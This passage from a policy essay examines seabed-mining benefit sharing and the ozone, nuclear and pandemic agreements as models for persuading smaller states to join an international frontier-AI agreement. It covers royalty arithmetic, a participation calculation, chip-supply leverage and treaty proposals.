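The Chamber held that a sponsor must exercise due diligence by passing suitable laws and making a real effort to enforce them, but does not guarantee its contractor's behaviour. The sponsor also has some duties of its own, such as taking a precautionary approach. It is liable only if it fails in these duties and the failure causes damage. If it has done what the law requires, it owes nothing, even when the contractor can't pay for all the damage. The Chamber recognised that this could leave some damage uncompensated, and suggested a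 trust fund.

The main duties are the same for rich and poor sponsors. The Chamber feared that companies would otherwise register in whichever state had the weakest rules, as shipowners do with flags of convenience. The concern was sensible, but the rule means Nauru must supervise machinery working more than 4 km below the surface to the same standard as Germany. A very small administration can pass the necessary law easily, but it will find it hard to show that it enforced the law.

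### Whether sponsorship counts as participation

The best argument for calling sponsorship participation is that a state without ships or capital has no other way to enter seabed mining. Sponsorship has also given Nauru influence out of proportion to its size. In June 2021, Nauru invoked a clause of the 1994 Agreement that gave the Council two years to finish the mining regulations. The Council missed the deadline, but the request made the regulations far more urgent. According to PINA, the Pacific news agency, Nauru's government says it wants seabed governance to stay workable for all countries, particularly small island states.

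Critics reply that the owners and most of the expected profit are abroad, and that Nauru's use of the two-year clause suited the company at least as well as the country. Neither the convention nor the 1994 Agreement defines "effective control". Some delegates think it depends on who owns and finances the contractor, while others think the state only has to register and regulate it. NORI would struggle to meet the ownership and financing test. Tsioumanis and colleagues describe some progress in July 2026 towards a test based on the facts of each case, but no agreed definition.

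Nauru has taken part in making the seabed rules. Its role in mining is much smaller, and is closer to Tonga's leasing of satellite positions than to the industry that developing states had hoped to build.

### The Enterprise remains an office

The Enterprise has an interim director-general, Eden Charles, but no mine, ship or capital. Charles follows metal markets, reviews data on the reserved areas and negotiates over how the draft regulations will treat the Enterprise. Nautilus proposed a joint venture in 2012 and Poland's government another in 2018, but neither led to mining.

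In July, Russia and India pointed out that members had still not defined the "sound commercial principles" that any joint venture must follow. China said the Enterprise could not work effectively until the Council had adopted mining regulations, and France thought some of the preparations were premature. The African Group asked for a clear roadmap.

Sponsorship has probably weakened the Enterprise's position. A company that wants a reserved site can offer the Enterprise a share in a joint venture, or find a small state to sponsor it for a fee and a modest payment per tonne. Charles stresses that the Enterprise has a right of first refusal over these sites, but this right is of little use to an organisation without money to invest.

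### How much there might be to share

The Council again failed to finish the mining regulations in July 2026, as Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026) reports, so contractors still don't know what they would pay. Negotiators have compared four systems, with modelling by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology:

- a fixed percentage of the value of the metal
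- a percentage that rises after the early years of production
- a percentage of the value combined with a share of profits
- a percentage that rises and falls with metal prices

A royalty on value is easy to check and pays out even in bad years, whereas a profit share brings in more when mining goes well but gives contractors a reason to inflate their costs. Members are also discussing an extra charge on contractors that pay little tax at home, so that they don't undercut other contractors.

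An early proposal set the royalty at 2% at first and 6% later. If a single mine produced metal worth $1 billion a year, the Authority would collect $20 million at the lower rate and $60 million at the higher one. Under the convention, the Authority covers its own running costs first, and its proposed budget is about $15.4 million a year. That would leave roughly $4.6 million at the lower rate and $44.6 million at the higher one. The actual remainder would be smaller, because the Authority would need inspectors before any mining began, and the Enterprise and the states that mine the same metals on land also have claims on the money.

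The claims of the land-based producers could exceed the whole sum. Oceans North, a Canadian conservation group, told the Council that, according to an economic model, land producers would lose $1.9 billion in a peak year of seabed mining, far more than the Authority would earn that year. The 1982 convention provided for a commission to study such losses, but it still has no members. In July the Council again put off deciding how to elect them.

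Bombaka and Tippet, in *Equity, Benefit-Sharing and Financial Architecture in the International Seabed Area*, conclude that the revenue proposals would return "virtually nothing" to developing countries. Greenpeace, which campaigns against seabed mining, commissioned the study, but the arithmetic above supports the same conclusion unless there are many mines.

### Dividing the money among states

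The International Seabed Authority's *Equitable Sharing of Financial and other Economic Benefits from Deep-Seabed Mining* starts from population, because the minerals belong to everyone, and then gives extra weight to poorer countries. Each state's share is

share = (population share × weight) ÷ (sum of the same product for all members)

where

weight = (world average income per person ÷ the state's income per person)^η

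The exponent η (eta) controls how strongly the formula favours poorer states. At 0, the weight is always 1 and only population matters. At 1, a state with half the income per person gets twice the weight. The study's basic version uses 1, an estimate based on how progressively UN members divide the cost of the UN budget.

The table applies this version to Sierra Leone and Brazil. It uses rounded figures for 2015 to 2017, the years of the study's data, when average world income was $14,359 per person.

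| Step | Sierra Leone | Brazil |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 7.5 million | 208 million |
| Share of members' population | 0.11% | 3.2% |
| Income per person | $500 | $9,000 |
| Weight | 28.7 | 1.6 |
| Population share × weight | 3.3% | 5.0% |
| Final share, after dividing by about 6 | 0.54% | 0.84% |
| Payment from $4.6 million | $25,000 | $39,000 |
| Payment from $44.6 million | $240,000 | $375,000 |

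The 6 is a rough total of the weighted population shares of all members. Sierra Leone would get about 18 times as much per person as Brazil, so the formula is very progressive. But even at the higher royalty, Sierra Leone would get about three cents per person a year.

Population still has a large effect on the shares, and on the same figures India would receive more than a quarter of the money. The study therefore tests two other versions, one with a minimum and a maximum share, and one that takes the square root of population share times weight before the final division. The square root reduces India's share from about 52 times Sierra Leone's to about seven times, which helps small states at the expense of people who live in large ones.

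Small payments to every government may not be worth the trouble. A 1971 UN report warned that early distributions would scatter the money, and thought it might be better to concentrate it on programmes for the poorest countries. Cooper's *A Framework for the Common Heritage Fund*, a consultant's proposal to the Authority, takes a similar view. It would set a maximum for each state, using the square-root formula with an allowance for vulnerability. To receive any of the money, a government would have to submit a qualifying proposal, with a grant of up to $15,000 to help prepare it.

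At the lower royalty, Sierra Leone's allocation would probably be only tens of thousands of dollars, and preparing the proposal to obtain it could cost a large part of that. The fund makes more sense if mining revenue grows. Costa Rica and Brazil want the Authority to study the other options too, and Costa Rica wants sharing rules in place before any mining starts.

### Licences from Washington

In April 2025 President Trump ordered US agencies to speed up licensing under the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act of 1980, including for the international seabed. A month earlier The Metals Company had announced that its American subsidiary would apply. Leticia Carvalho, the Authority's secretary-general, responded that any unilateral mining would violate international law. The United States maintains that, as a non-member, it is free to license its own companies.

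The American system has no counterpart to the Authority's royalty, because the 1980 tax meant to finance a sharing fund lapsed after ten years. Trump's order asked officials to report on whether an international benefit-sharing mechanism was feasible, but any sharing would be at Washington's discretion.

The Metals Company's application has moved furthest. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which issues the licences, certified the exploration part of it, the first such certification since Trump returned to office. Conservation groups sued on 30 September, arguing that NOAA had withheld documents the public was entitled to see (Center for Biological Diversity, *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit*, 2026). Certification does not itself grant a licence, and the company said in November that it expected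 a decision by mid-December on both its exploration licence and its commercial mining permit (Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, 2026).

Other companies have also applied, including Deep Sea Minerals Corp., which passed an initial check in June, according to Schuler (2026), in *NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move*. On 20 November the administration awarded its first exploration leases for seabed minerals, after a company bid $6 million for 31.5 million acres, or about 19 cents an acre. But these leases are in US federal waters, where the Authority has no role, according to Tomassoni (2026), in *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases*.

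The applications for the international seabed overlap about 80,000 square kilometres of reserved areas, slightly more than the size of one Pacific contract area. A state that never joined the convention is now testing whether the promise of reserved areas will hold. Charles told the Council that if these sites were compromised, Pardo and the others who wrote the common heritage into law would be "turning in their graves".

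### How the Authority responded

In July 2025 the Council asked its Legal and Technical Commission, a body of elected experts, to find out whether any contractors were breaking their obligations. In January 2026 Carvalho wrote to all 21 contractors. Each replied that it had nothing to report, and two added that the inquiry was unlawful.

NORI and TOML then brought a case against the Authority before the Seabed Disputes Chamber, the Chamber's first contested case. On 18 July 2026 the Chamber ordered the Authority to explain the procedure behind the inquiry and told both sides not to aggravate the dispute. *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) notes that these orders do not decide the merits, but Nauru's government described them as a ruling in NORI's favour. The Authority has said that its inquiry continues.

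Two days after the orders, the Council extended NORI's contract by five years. Many delegations wanted to keep the extension separate from the inquiry, and the Commission had found that NORI met the conditions. Costa Rica and Chile argued that a contractor's compliance record should count in extension decisions. Greenpeace complained that data NORI collected under its contract had helped its American sister company apply to Washington. The extension allows The Metals Company to keep its exclusive rights under the Authority while it seeks permission to mine outside the Authority's system.

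The law may have left the Council little choice, but the decision shows how little control it has over contractors. An AI agreement that gives a developer access or certification could make it a condition from the start that no company in the developer's group operates outside the rules.

### What keeps other states inside

If American companies mine under American licences, the Authority will collect no royalties from them. It will also have less bargaining power with its remaining contractors, because a high royalty would give those able to obtain a US licence a reason to leave. The revenue it has promised to share will then be limited to what contractors will pay for the advantages of its licence.

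Those advantages are real. Members of the convention must not recognise rights to seabed minerals that anyone acquires outside the Authority's rules, so a company with only an American licence may have trouble with banks, insurers and buyers elsewhere. It may also need suppliers from member states. The Metals Company's engineering partner, for instance, is Allseas, a Swiss-Dutch offshore contractor. In *Combating unregulated mining*, Wang (2026), a law scholar at Tianjin University, proposes copying the rules against illegal fishing, which let governments refuse ports, markets and subsidies to vessels that ignore them. Such measures would put pressure on American miners without requiring the United States to join any agreement.

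Some obligations may bind the United States even though it has not joined the convention. Mathlouthi (2026) argues in *The plume carries no flag* that the duties to prevent pollution and to assess environmental damage in advance are customary law, which also applies to states outside the convention, and that these duties can be separated from the bargain over who gets the minerals. It would be much harder to show that custom requires a state to pay a royalty, since nobody has ever paid one.

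Most members have more practical reasons to stay. They want the convention's economic zones and navigation rules, and those with exploration contracts want other governments to respect their exclusive rights. China, which holds the most contracts, told the Council that finishing the regulations was the best answer to unilateral mining. Another 46 countries support a moratorium or a pause, so they have no interest in issuing mining licences of their own.

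Members have also given up little by staying in the regime. No contractor has had to pay a share of its sales, and no government has had to turn away a valuable cargo. Even so, members could not agree in July whether to ask the Seabed Disputes Chamber about the legal consequences of mining outside the regime. Malta, Pardo's country, is now helping them draft the questions.

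## How the ozone, nuclear and pandemic agreements traded money or access for participation

Members of the seabed regime have waited since 1994 for mining income to share. Governments have tried other ways of bringing in states with less technology. They paid developing countries to give up chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and they offered nuclear technology to states that renounced nuclear weapons. They are now negotiating what vaccine makers owe the countries that supply samples of dangerous viruses.

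### Why China and India stayed out of the ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet radiation. The most important were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam. Rich countries had caused most of the damage. In 1987 developed states had less than a quarter of the world's population but consumed 88% of the CFCs (Pfluger 2010, *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements*).

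Rich countries could not repair the ozone layer alone, because poorer countries were just starting to buy refrigerators, which used CFCs. China had twelve CFC factories by 1989 and India had four. Pfluger cites a projection that growth in China, India, Indonesia and Brazil would be enough to double CFC production from its 1986 level, even if all four followed the treaty's rules.

The Montreal Protocol let a developing country that used less than 0.3 kg of the controlled chemicals per person a year postpone each limit by ten years. China and India found this inadequate because it only delayed the cost of switching to substitutes. Both refused to join unless industrialised countries paid the whole extra cost.

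The treaty also restricted trade with states that stayed out. Members had to stop buying CFCs from non-members in January 1990 and stop selling to them in January 1993. They also agreed to list products containing CFCs, then ban imports of those products from non-members, and to discourage sales of CFC technology to non-members.

### What the 1990 fund offered

In June 1990 the members of the Montreal Protocol met in London and created the Multilateral Fund. Under UNEP's *Decision II/8*, the fund pays "all agreed incremental costs" of developing members, meaning the extra cost of complying with the treaty. For example, if a refrigerator factory needs new machinery anyway, at $2 million, and machinery for an ozone-safe coolant costs $3 million, the fund would pay the $1 million difference. Under the principles in UNEP's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990),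 claimants should choose the most cost-effective option and subtract any savings from their claims. Because the costs must be agreed, a claimant cannot set the amount itself.

Industrialised members pay into the ozone agreement's fund in the same proportions as they fund the UN, and the money must be additional to their other aid. The fund started with $160 million for 1991 to 1993. UNEP's *Annex IV* allowed members to raise this by up to $80 million "when more countries become Parties". The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that the United States would contribute a quarter of the full $240 million, or $60 million.

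The terms do not name China or India, but the members almost certainly had them in mind. Mostafa Tolba, who ran the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), told the London meeting that two of the states still outside represented over a third of mankind. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, offered at least $9 million, rising to $15 million if other major consumers joined. Making the increase conditional let donors offer more without having to pay the extra if those countries stayed out.

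Recipients also gained some leverage over donors. The amended treaty acknowledges that developing members' ability to meet their limits depends on receiving the money and technology. A developing member that cannot comply because the help has not come may notify the others, and nobody can start non-compliance proceedings against it until the members have considered its case. Donors and recipients have equal numbers of seats on the committee that runs the fund. When the full membership cannot reach consensus on the fund, a decision needs two thirds of the votes, including a majority of each group.

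India's delegate said the new text met many of her government's concerns and that she would recommend it. China's delegate also promised to recommend it. According to LegaCarta's *Protocol to the 1985 Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer*, China ratified on 14 June 1991 and India on 19 June 1992. The treaty now has 198 parties, including every UN member.

One large potential donor, which UNEP's report does not name, insisted in London that the fund should not become a precedent. Reagan had raised a similar worry about the seabed, and this time the negotiators addressed it by adding a sentence that the arrangement was without prejudice to future arrangements on other environmental issues. An AI agreement could include the same sentence without any loss to latecomer states.

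### Money, trade limits and cheap substitutes

China and India stayed out of the treaty when it already included trade limits, and agreed to join only once the fund was on offer. Both made their own CFCs, so a ban on buying them was a weak threat. Losing export markets mattered more to China than to India, which sold few such products abroad. Pfluger concludes that payments, backed by the threat of sanctions, were the main factor for both countries.

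A country without a CFC factory was in a much weaker position. By 1990 the members accounted for over 90% of the world's production and consumption, so from January 1993 a non-member would have had trouble finding a supplier. Governments seem to have noticed, since 26 states, including Barbados, Jamaica, Niger and Peru, joined between October 1992 and March 1993, compared with 11 in all of 1991. Fear of losing supplies can't explain all of this increase, because members also decided in November 1992 to make the fund permanent.

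Cheap substitutes for CFCs kept the cost low enough for donors to accept. DuPont and other producers first complained that alternatives were costly and unrealistic, then developed them fairly quickly. Consumers didn't care which coolant their refrigerators used. The Montreal Protocol's amended preamble calls the amount of money needed "predictable", a description donors could not have accepted if nobody had known what would replace CFCs.

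The substitutes therefore made the bargain affordable, the fund brought in the two states most able to undermine it, and the trade limits probably did more than the fund to bring in small importers. Nobody can measure each one's share of the effect, because they all operated at once. Pfluger doubts that other environmental treaties can repeat the combination. The same doubt applies to AI, because a developer that accepts a cap on training gives up a more capable model and may have nothing equivalent to sell, whereas a refrigerator factory can switch coolants and still make the same refrigerator.

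### Complaints about the fund

India soon complained that it had received too little money. Sharma (1995), in *The phase continues*, wrote that India had expected about $2 billion and had received just over $10 million. In 1999 the fund agreed to pay China $150 million and India $82 million to end their CFC production.

India also feared depending on substitutes that only foreign companies could make, and wanted those companies to hand over the technology outright. The London text commits each member to "take every practicable step" to ensure transfers on "fair and most favourable conditions". That wording binds governments, but companies owned the patents, and many were reluctant to give them up. The fund could help a factory pay for a licence. This was less than India wanted, but developers had much less reason to resist it than the seabed clause that obliged miners to equip a competitor.

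Members negotiate the size of the fund every three years. An expert panel estimates what developing members need, which gives both sides a figure to argue from. Mantell reported that for 2003 to 2005, developing countries asked for $924 million while the experts estimated $548 million to $600 million. The members settled on $573 million. The Multilateral Fund's published budgets stayed between $450 million and $573 million from 1994 to 2023, then rose to $965 million for 2024 to 2026.

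The latest round went worse for the recipients. Most of the work now concerns hydrofluorocarbons, powerful greenhouse gases that replaced CFCs and that members agreed in 2016 to reduce. The experts put the need for 2027 to 2029 at between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). In Kigali in November 2026 the members agreed on $695 million, between 41% and 57% of the estimate. The Ozone Secretariat, which serves the treaty's members, called the support adequate. Many delegates disagreed, according to EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026). Only $360 million of the total is new money, and the other $335 million is left over from earlier rounds, so slow spending is part of the problem, along with low donor contributions.

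### The nuclear bargain

Nuclear technology is closer to AI because the same equipment can serve peaceful and dangerous purposes. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, lets the five states that had exploded a nuclear weapon before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) keep their weapons while they negotiate disarmament in good faith. All other members renounce nuclear weapons and accept safeguards, the inspections and accounting that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use.

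In return, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information, with particular consideration for the needs of developing areas.

Nearly every state has joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan never did, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Factors other than the promise of nuclear technology account for most of the membership. Many members had no prospect of building a bomb and gave up little by renouncing one, while others relied on American or Soviet protection and came under pressure to sign. France and China already had weapons and joined only in 1992.

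Technical cooperation is the part of the promise that most poor members have seen. The IAEA helps them to set up radiotherapy units, breed hardier crops and train staff. Each year it sets a funding target for this work, around €90 million in the early 2020s, and suggests a contribution for each member. Donors usually meet most of the target, so the programme is stable in practice, but the contributions are voluntary. The IAEA funds safeguards, which include inspections, mainly from its regular budget, to which every member must contribute. Developing members have objected to this difference for decades.

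Article V of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty promised members without nuclear weapons the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, at a price that excluded the cost of research. When the treaty was drafted in the 1960s, engineers hoped to use such explosions to dig canals and release natural gas. The technique proved dirty and uneconomic, and no state ever received it under the article. In 2000 the members agreed to read Article V in light of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which left it with no practical use. The article protected latecomers against high prices but made no provision for the technology failing.

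### Supplier controls and the fuel bank

In 1974 India, which had not joined the NPT, tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The test alarmed the countries that sold nuclear equipment, and seven of them, led by the United States, began meeting in London. In 1978 this Nuclear Suppliers Group published common export rules. Its members agreed to be especially careful about exporting plants that enrich uranium or extract plutonium, because these can produce material for bombs. In 1992 the group added a rule that a buyer must normally accept IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear activities.

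Many developing members of the NPT saw the suppliers' new conditions as a breach of Article IV, because they had accepted inspections in return for technology and had not negotiated these conditions. The suppliers had a reasonable legal answer, because the right in Article IV is subject to the ban on weapons, and the treaty does not oblige anyone to sell a particular machine. They also had a practical argument, because the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan had taken centrifuge designs from the Netherlands, and his network later sold the technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea.

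The suppliers' case became much harder to defend in 2008, when the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its rule on full safeguards. The United States wanted nuclear trade with India, which had opened its civilian reactors to inspection but kept its weapons. India got much of what Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty offers without joining the treaty, benefits which Brazil and Egypt had renounced weapons to get. A latecomer state considering an AI agreement could fairly ask whether a powerful state that stays outside will later get the same terms.

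The fuel bank is meant to address a different worry, that a supplier might cut off a state's reactor fuel for political reasons. If states trust the supply, they have less reason to enrich uranium themselves. The investor Warren Buffett pledged $50 million in 2006 on condition that governments contributed another $100 million. Kazakhstan agreed to host the bank, which received about 90 tonnes of uranium in 2019, roughly enough for one large reactor.

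A state can buy from the IAEA's fuel bank only if exceptional circumstances have interrupted its normal supply and its safeguards are in good order. It pays the market price and does not have to give up its right to enrich uranium. No state is publicly known to have bought any fuel. This may be because the bank's existence deters cut-offs, or because the commercial market was already reliable enough. The bank took thirteen years to fill and would not support a country with several reactors for long.

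Several AI proposals borrow from these institutions. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an International AI Agency that would promote research, access and benefit sharing while monitoring compliance with safety rules. Under a companion Secure Chips Agreement, only states that met the agency's standards could import the most advanced chips. Belfield thinks AI chips would be easier to control than nuclear goods, because each good that the Nuclear Suppliers Group restricts has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in making AI chips have between one and three.

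That concentration would make refusing sales effective, but would also leave latecomers dependent on the goodwill of very few governments. The nuclear suppliers tightened their terms after most states had already joined, and chip sellers could do the same. Latecomer states would get a better deal if the treaty set out when a supplier may refuse a sale. Belfield also concedes that the scheme would be much less attractive if better algorithms reduced the need for chips, because developers would then have less need for what the agency controls.

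### Pandemic samples in return for vaccines

Poorer states have bargaining power in pandemics because vaccine makers need samples or genetic sequences of a new virus, which may well appear first in a country that makes no vaccines. In late 2006 Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples to the World Health Organization (WHO) after learning that an Australian company had used an Indonesian strain to develop a vaccine. Governments responded in 2011 with a framework for influenza, under which companies that receive samples sign contracts to supply WHO in a pandemic. Manufacturers also contribute $28 million a year to help countries prepare.

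The World Health Assembly adopted a much broader text, the Pandemic Agreement, on 20 May 2025. WHO describes it as legally binding, but it is not yet in force. Under Article 12, participating manufacturers would aim to give WHO rapid access to 20% of their production of vaccines, medicines and tests during a pandemic emergency. They would donate at least 10% of their production, and WHO could buy the rest of the 20% at affordable prices. WHO would distribute the products according to need.

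Manufacturers made roughly 11 billion Covid-19 vaccine doses in 2021. If all the manufacturers had joined the new system and governments had allowed the doses to be exported, WHO would have received about 2.2 billion, at least 1.1 billion of them free. That is roughly double the billion or so doses that COVAX, the scheme that supplied poorer countries, had delivered by mid-January 2022.

The percentages have no effect until governments finish an annex on pathogen access and benefit sharing. Governments cannot sign the agreement until the Assembly adopts the annex, and 60 of them must then ratify it. Negotiators missed the May 2026 deadline for the annex. In September, Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026) reported a warning about the delay by one of the agreement's architects. A further round ended on 13 November without a final text, and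 the new target is adoption in May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

Much of the dispute concerns who controls the samples and data. *WHO* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), written for the campaign group Third World Network, describes disagreement over which pathogens the system covers, which laboratories and databases may take part, and whom its advisory group reports to. Each of these affects whether anyone can trace a vaccine back to the country that supplied the virus.

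African governments have proposed that samples and data stay with countries or regional centres. Manufacturers would get access only after accepting a data agreement and signing a benefit-sharing contract with WHO. *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that Algeria, speaking for these governments, said "access by design and benefit by convenience" would not earn the trust of suppliers. Indonesia, speaking for another group of countries, said that nobody wants to depend on charity.

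The suppliers' position is weakened by how easily genetic sequences can be copied. If laboratories publish a sequence openly, a company can design a vaccine without obtaining a sample or signing an agreement. Pakistan, speaking for its region, replied that finding a sequence somewhere is not the same as "timely, lawful, transparent, and traceable access". That is true, and a company may value a reliable legal source, but in an emergency it would probably use whatever sequence it found first. The problem is worse for latecomer states that want to bargain with their data in AI, because developers have already copied so much of it.

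Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, WHO's director-general, urged the negotiators in November not to design a perfect system for all time. The influenza framework supports his advice, since governments reached agreement by limiting it to a single disease. However, those who supply samples have reason to be careful about the terms, because they would start sharing samples immediately but vaccines would come only in a pandemic.

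### Who paid, when, and what outsiders lost

| Agreement | Who pays | When payment starts | What non-members lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | Industrialised members, by the UN scale | In 1991, eight years before developing members' first CFC limit | Trade in CFCs and some products with members; money from the fund |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Volunteers, for technical cooperation; buyers, for reactors and fuel | When a donor or supplier decides | Most nuclear trade, although India won an exemption |
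| Pandemic Agreement | Manufacturers that sign contracts with WHO | In a pandemic emergency, once the annex is in force | Not settled; published sequences would still reach them |

The ozone fund's timing matters as much as its size. Developing members received money from 1991 but faced no limit on their CFCs until 1999, so a government could see whether the donors paid before it had to act. NPT members, by contrast, accept inspections from the start with no guarantee that they will receive the technology. Applying the ozone timing to an AI agreement would mean paying for testing staff, electricity or computing before a latecomer state takes on costly duties.

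Trade limits are harder to copy for AI. CFC importers joined the ozone agreement partly to keep their existing supply. Many latecomer states can't get advanced chips in quantity now, and a treaty would not by itself loosen US export licensing. Refusing chips to non-members would put pressure on those states only if signing made chips easier for them to buy.

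## Working out whose participation an AI agreement needs

Payments and trade limits both work by changing how a government compares signing with staying out. A drafter can write that comparison as a short calculation, which shows roughly how much a state would want for its signature and whether anyone has a reason to pay it.

### The participation calculation

A state does at least as well by joining as by staying out when

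G + P ≥ C + O

- G is the gain the state gets only by signing, such as test results that members share with one another.
- P is the payment, in money or in kind.
- C is the cost of joining, which includes staff time for reports and inspections and whatever business the limits rule out.
- O is the outside option, counting only what the state would have to give up if it signed.

If a cap on training makes Barbados safer whether or not Barbados signs, that safety belongs in neither G nor O. The same goes for aid from a rival power that Barbados could keep after signing.

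The other members' condition is P ≤ V, where V is what they would expect to lose if the state stayed out. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that a developer would move to the state to escape the rules, and that this would cost the members 150. V is then 15. These numbers are invented, and the unit could be billions of dollars.

Suppose a state with large data centres would gain 1 from shared test results by signing and lose 3 through inspections and lost business, a net loss of 2. A rival power has offered it 4 to stay out, so it needs a payment of at least 6 to sign. The other members gain by paying anything up to 15. The amount they agree on depends mostly on which side is hurt less by delay.

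By contrast, the agreement would lose only 0.1 without a state that has almost no compute, because no developer could train a large model there. Joining would cost that state 0.5 in staff time, and it has no rival offer, so it needs 0.5 to join. The other members have reason to pay only 0.1, and the state has no leverage to get more. Somebody must therefore pay the difference for another reason, such as the state's need, or the drafter must reduce the cost of membership.

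Lowering the cost of membership is often the better remedy. If a state without large data centres only had to file a short declaration each year, its cost of joining might fall from 0.5 to 0.05, and a payment of 0.1 would more than cover it. The IAEA does something similar for roughly a hundred states with little nuclear material, whose "small quantities protocols" suspend most inspections. It tightened these protocols in 2005 because the original version stopped inspectors from checking whether a state still qualified. An AI agreement should let inspectors check this from the start, since a state can build a data centre in a year or two.

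### Holdouts, penalties and broken promises

The value of a state's signature depends on who else has signed. Suppose three states could each host the runaway developer, and each wants 6 in return for joining. Signing up only one achieves nothing, because the developer can go to either of the others. Signing up all three prevents the loss of 15 but requires giving them 18 in total, so the members would do better to leave these states out and restrict their supply of chips.

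With two such states, the total price is 12 and the deal is worth making. But once the first has signed, the second knows its signature is worth the full 15 and may hold out for nearly all of it. Members can reduce this risk by negotiating with both at once and paying neither until both have signed.

Penalties lower the price of a state's participation by reducing its outside option, O. If the state with data centres would lose 3 in chip supplies by staying out, its outside option falls from 4 to 1 and it will sign for 3 instead of 6. This works only on states that have something to lose, and members also lose sales and face resentment.

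A government that distrusts the payer will need to be promised more before it joins. If it thinks the payer is only 50% likely to keep its word, it will value a promised 12 at 6. *Sharing the AI Windfall*, an essay on what the United States might offer other governments, describes credibility as a key problem and suggests phased steps that either side can reverse, and assets held in escrow. The essay also warns that these tools may stop working if one state gets so far ahead in AI that it can break a promise with almost no consequences.

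Drafters will have to estimate most of these quantities, and every state has a reason to exaggerate its costs and its rival offers. Paying for leverage may also encourage states to acquire some, much as Tonga filed for orbital positions it did not need. Basing payments on the data centres a state had before negotiations began would partly address this.

### What makes a signature valuable

States that host data centres have leverage because developers might relocate to them. The United Arab Emirates is the clearest case. In May 2025, it and the United States announced plans for a campus in Abu Dhabi that would eventually draw 5 gigawatts. But a developer that moved there to escape an agreement would still need chips, most of which are American, and Washington could refuse to license further exports. It would also need staff willing to move and customers in states that had not banned its products.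 Relocation is therefore a fairly small risk if the United States enforces the agreement, and American developers have no need to move if it stays out.

States that supply the chip industry have much more leverage. The Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of the fast memory used with those chips. Without the Netherlands and South Korea, an agreement's members could not reliably deny chips to outsiders.

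Taiwan, where TSMC makes the chips, matters at least as much, but it is not a UN member and could not sign an ordinary UN treaty. It does belong to the World Trade Organization as a separate customs territory and takes part in Pacific tuna management as a "fishing entity". A frontier AI agreement would need a similar designation for Taiwan, and China would have to accept it.

Minerals give latecomers less leverage than their governments suggest. DR Congo pushed up the world price of cobalt by suspending exports in February 2025 and later replacing the ban with quotas. But chipmakers use so little cobalt that they could outbid other buyers. Gallium matters more for some kinds of chip, and China dominates its supply, so a frontier state holds most of the mineral leverage in AI.

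A vote in the UN General Assembly can help create a forum or a fund, but it cannot oblige the United States or China to limit anything. Funding a new UN body requires a two-thirds majority, and those two governments are together responsible for about 42% of the regular budget. Votes can bring in aid when they are scarce. Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker, in *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (2006), found that American aid to a country rose by 59% on average while it held one of the Council's rotating seats. A single vote in the 193-member Assembly seldom decides anything, so it is worth much less.

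Legitimacy works differently because it depends on how many states join. Suppose fifty small states each need 0.5 to join, or 25 in total. If each is worth 0.1 separately, the total of 5 doesn't justify paying them. But if their joining together led other governments to accept the rules as global rather than a club's, that might be worth 30. Small states therefore have good reason to negotiate as a group. But this calculation is flawed because governments that sign for money confer less legitimacy than those that helped write the text. For these states, a role in the drafting may be worth more to both sides than a payment.

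### How treaty proposals treat states that stay out

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, has published the strictest of the detailed proposals. The institute expects superintelligence, meaning AI better than people at every mental task, to cause human extinction if developers build it with anything like current methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would begin with the United States and China and invite all other countries to join. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps a computer performs) and monitor those above 10^22. The EU's AI Act classes general-purpose models as a systemic risk only above 10^25.

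States that joined would get security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Members would deny outsiders AI chips and the equipment to make them, and could also impose economic sanctions and visa bans. If an outsider worked towards superintelligence anyway, members could use "other means at their disposal" to disrupt the work, which presumably includes sabotage and military force.

Scher and colleagues think that a coalition led by the two frontier states could bring in or suppress every other potential developer. Such a coalition would make staying out so unattractive that few states would need to be paid to join.

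The proposal's own rules suggest that smaller states would matter more than this. Any group of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performs about 10^15 useful operations a second, sixteen would take a week to reach the monitoring threshold and two years to reach the banned level. Many universities and hospitals could afford that many chips, so inspectors would need cooperation from many governments.

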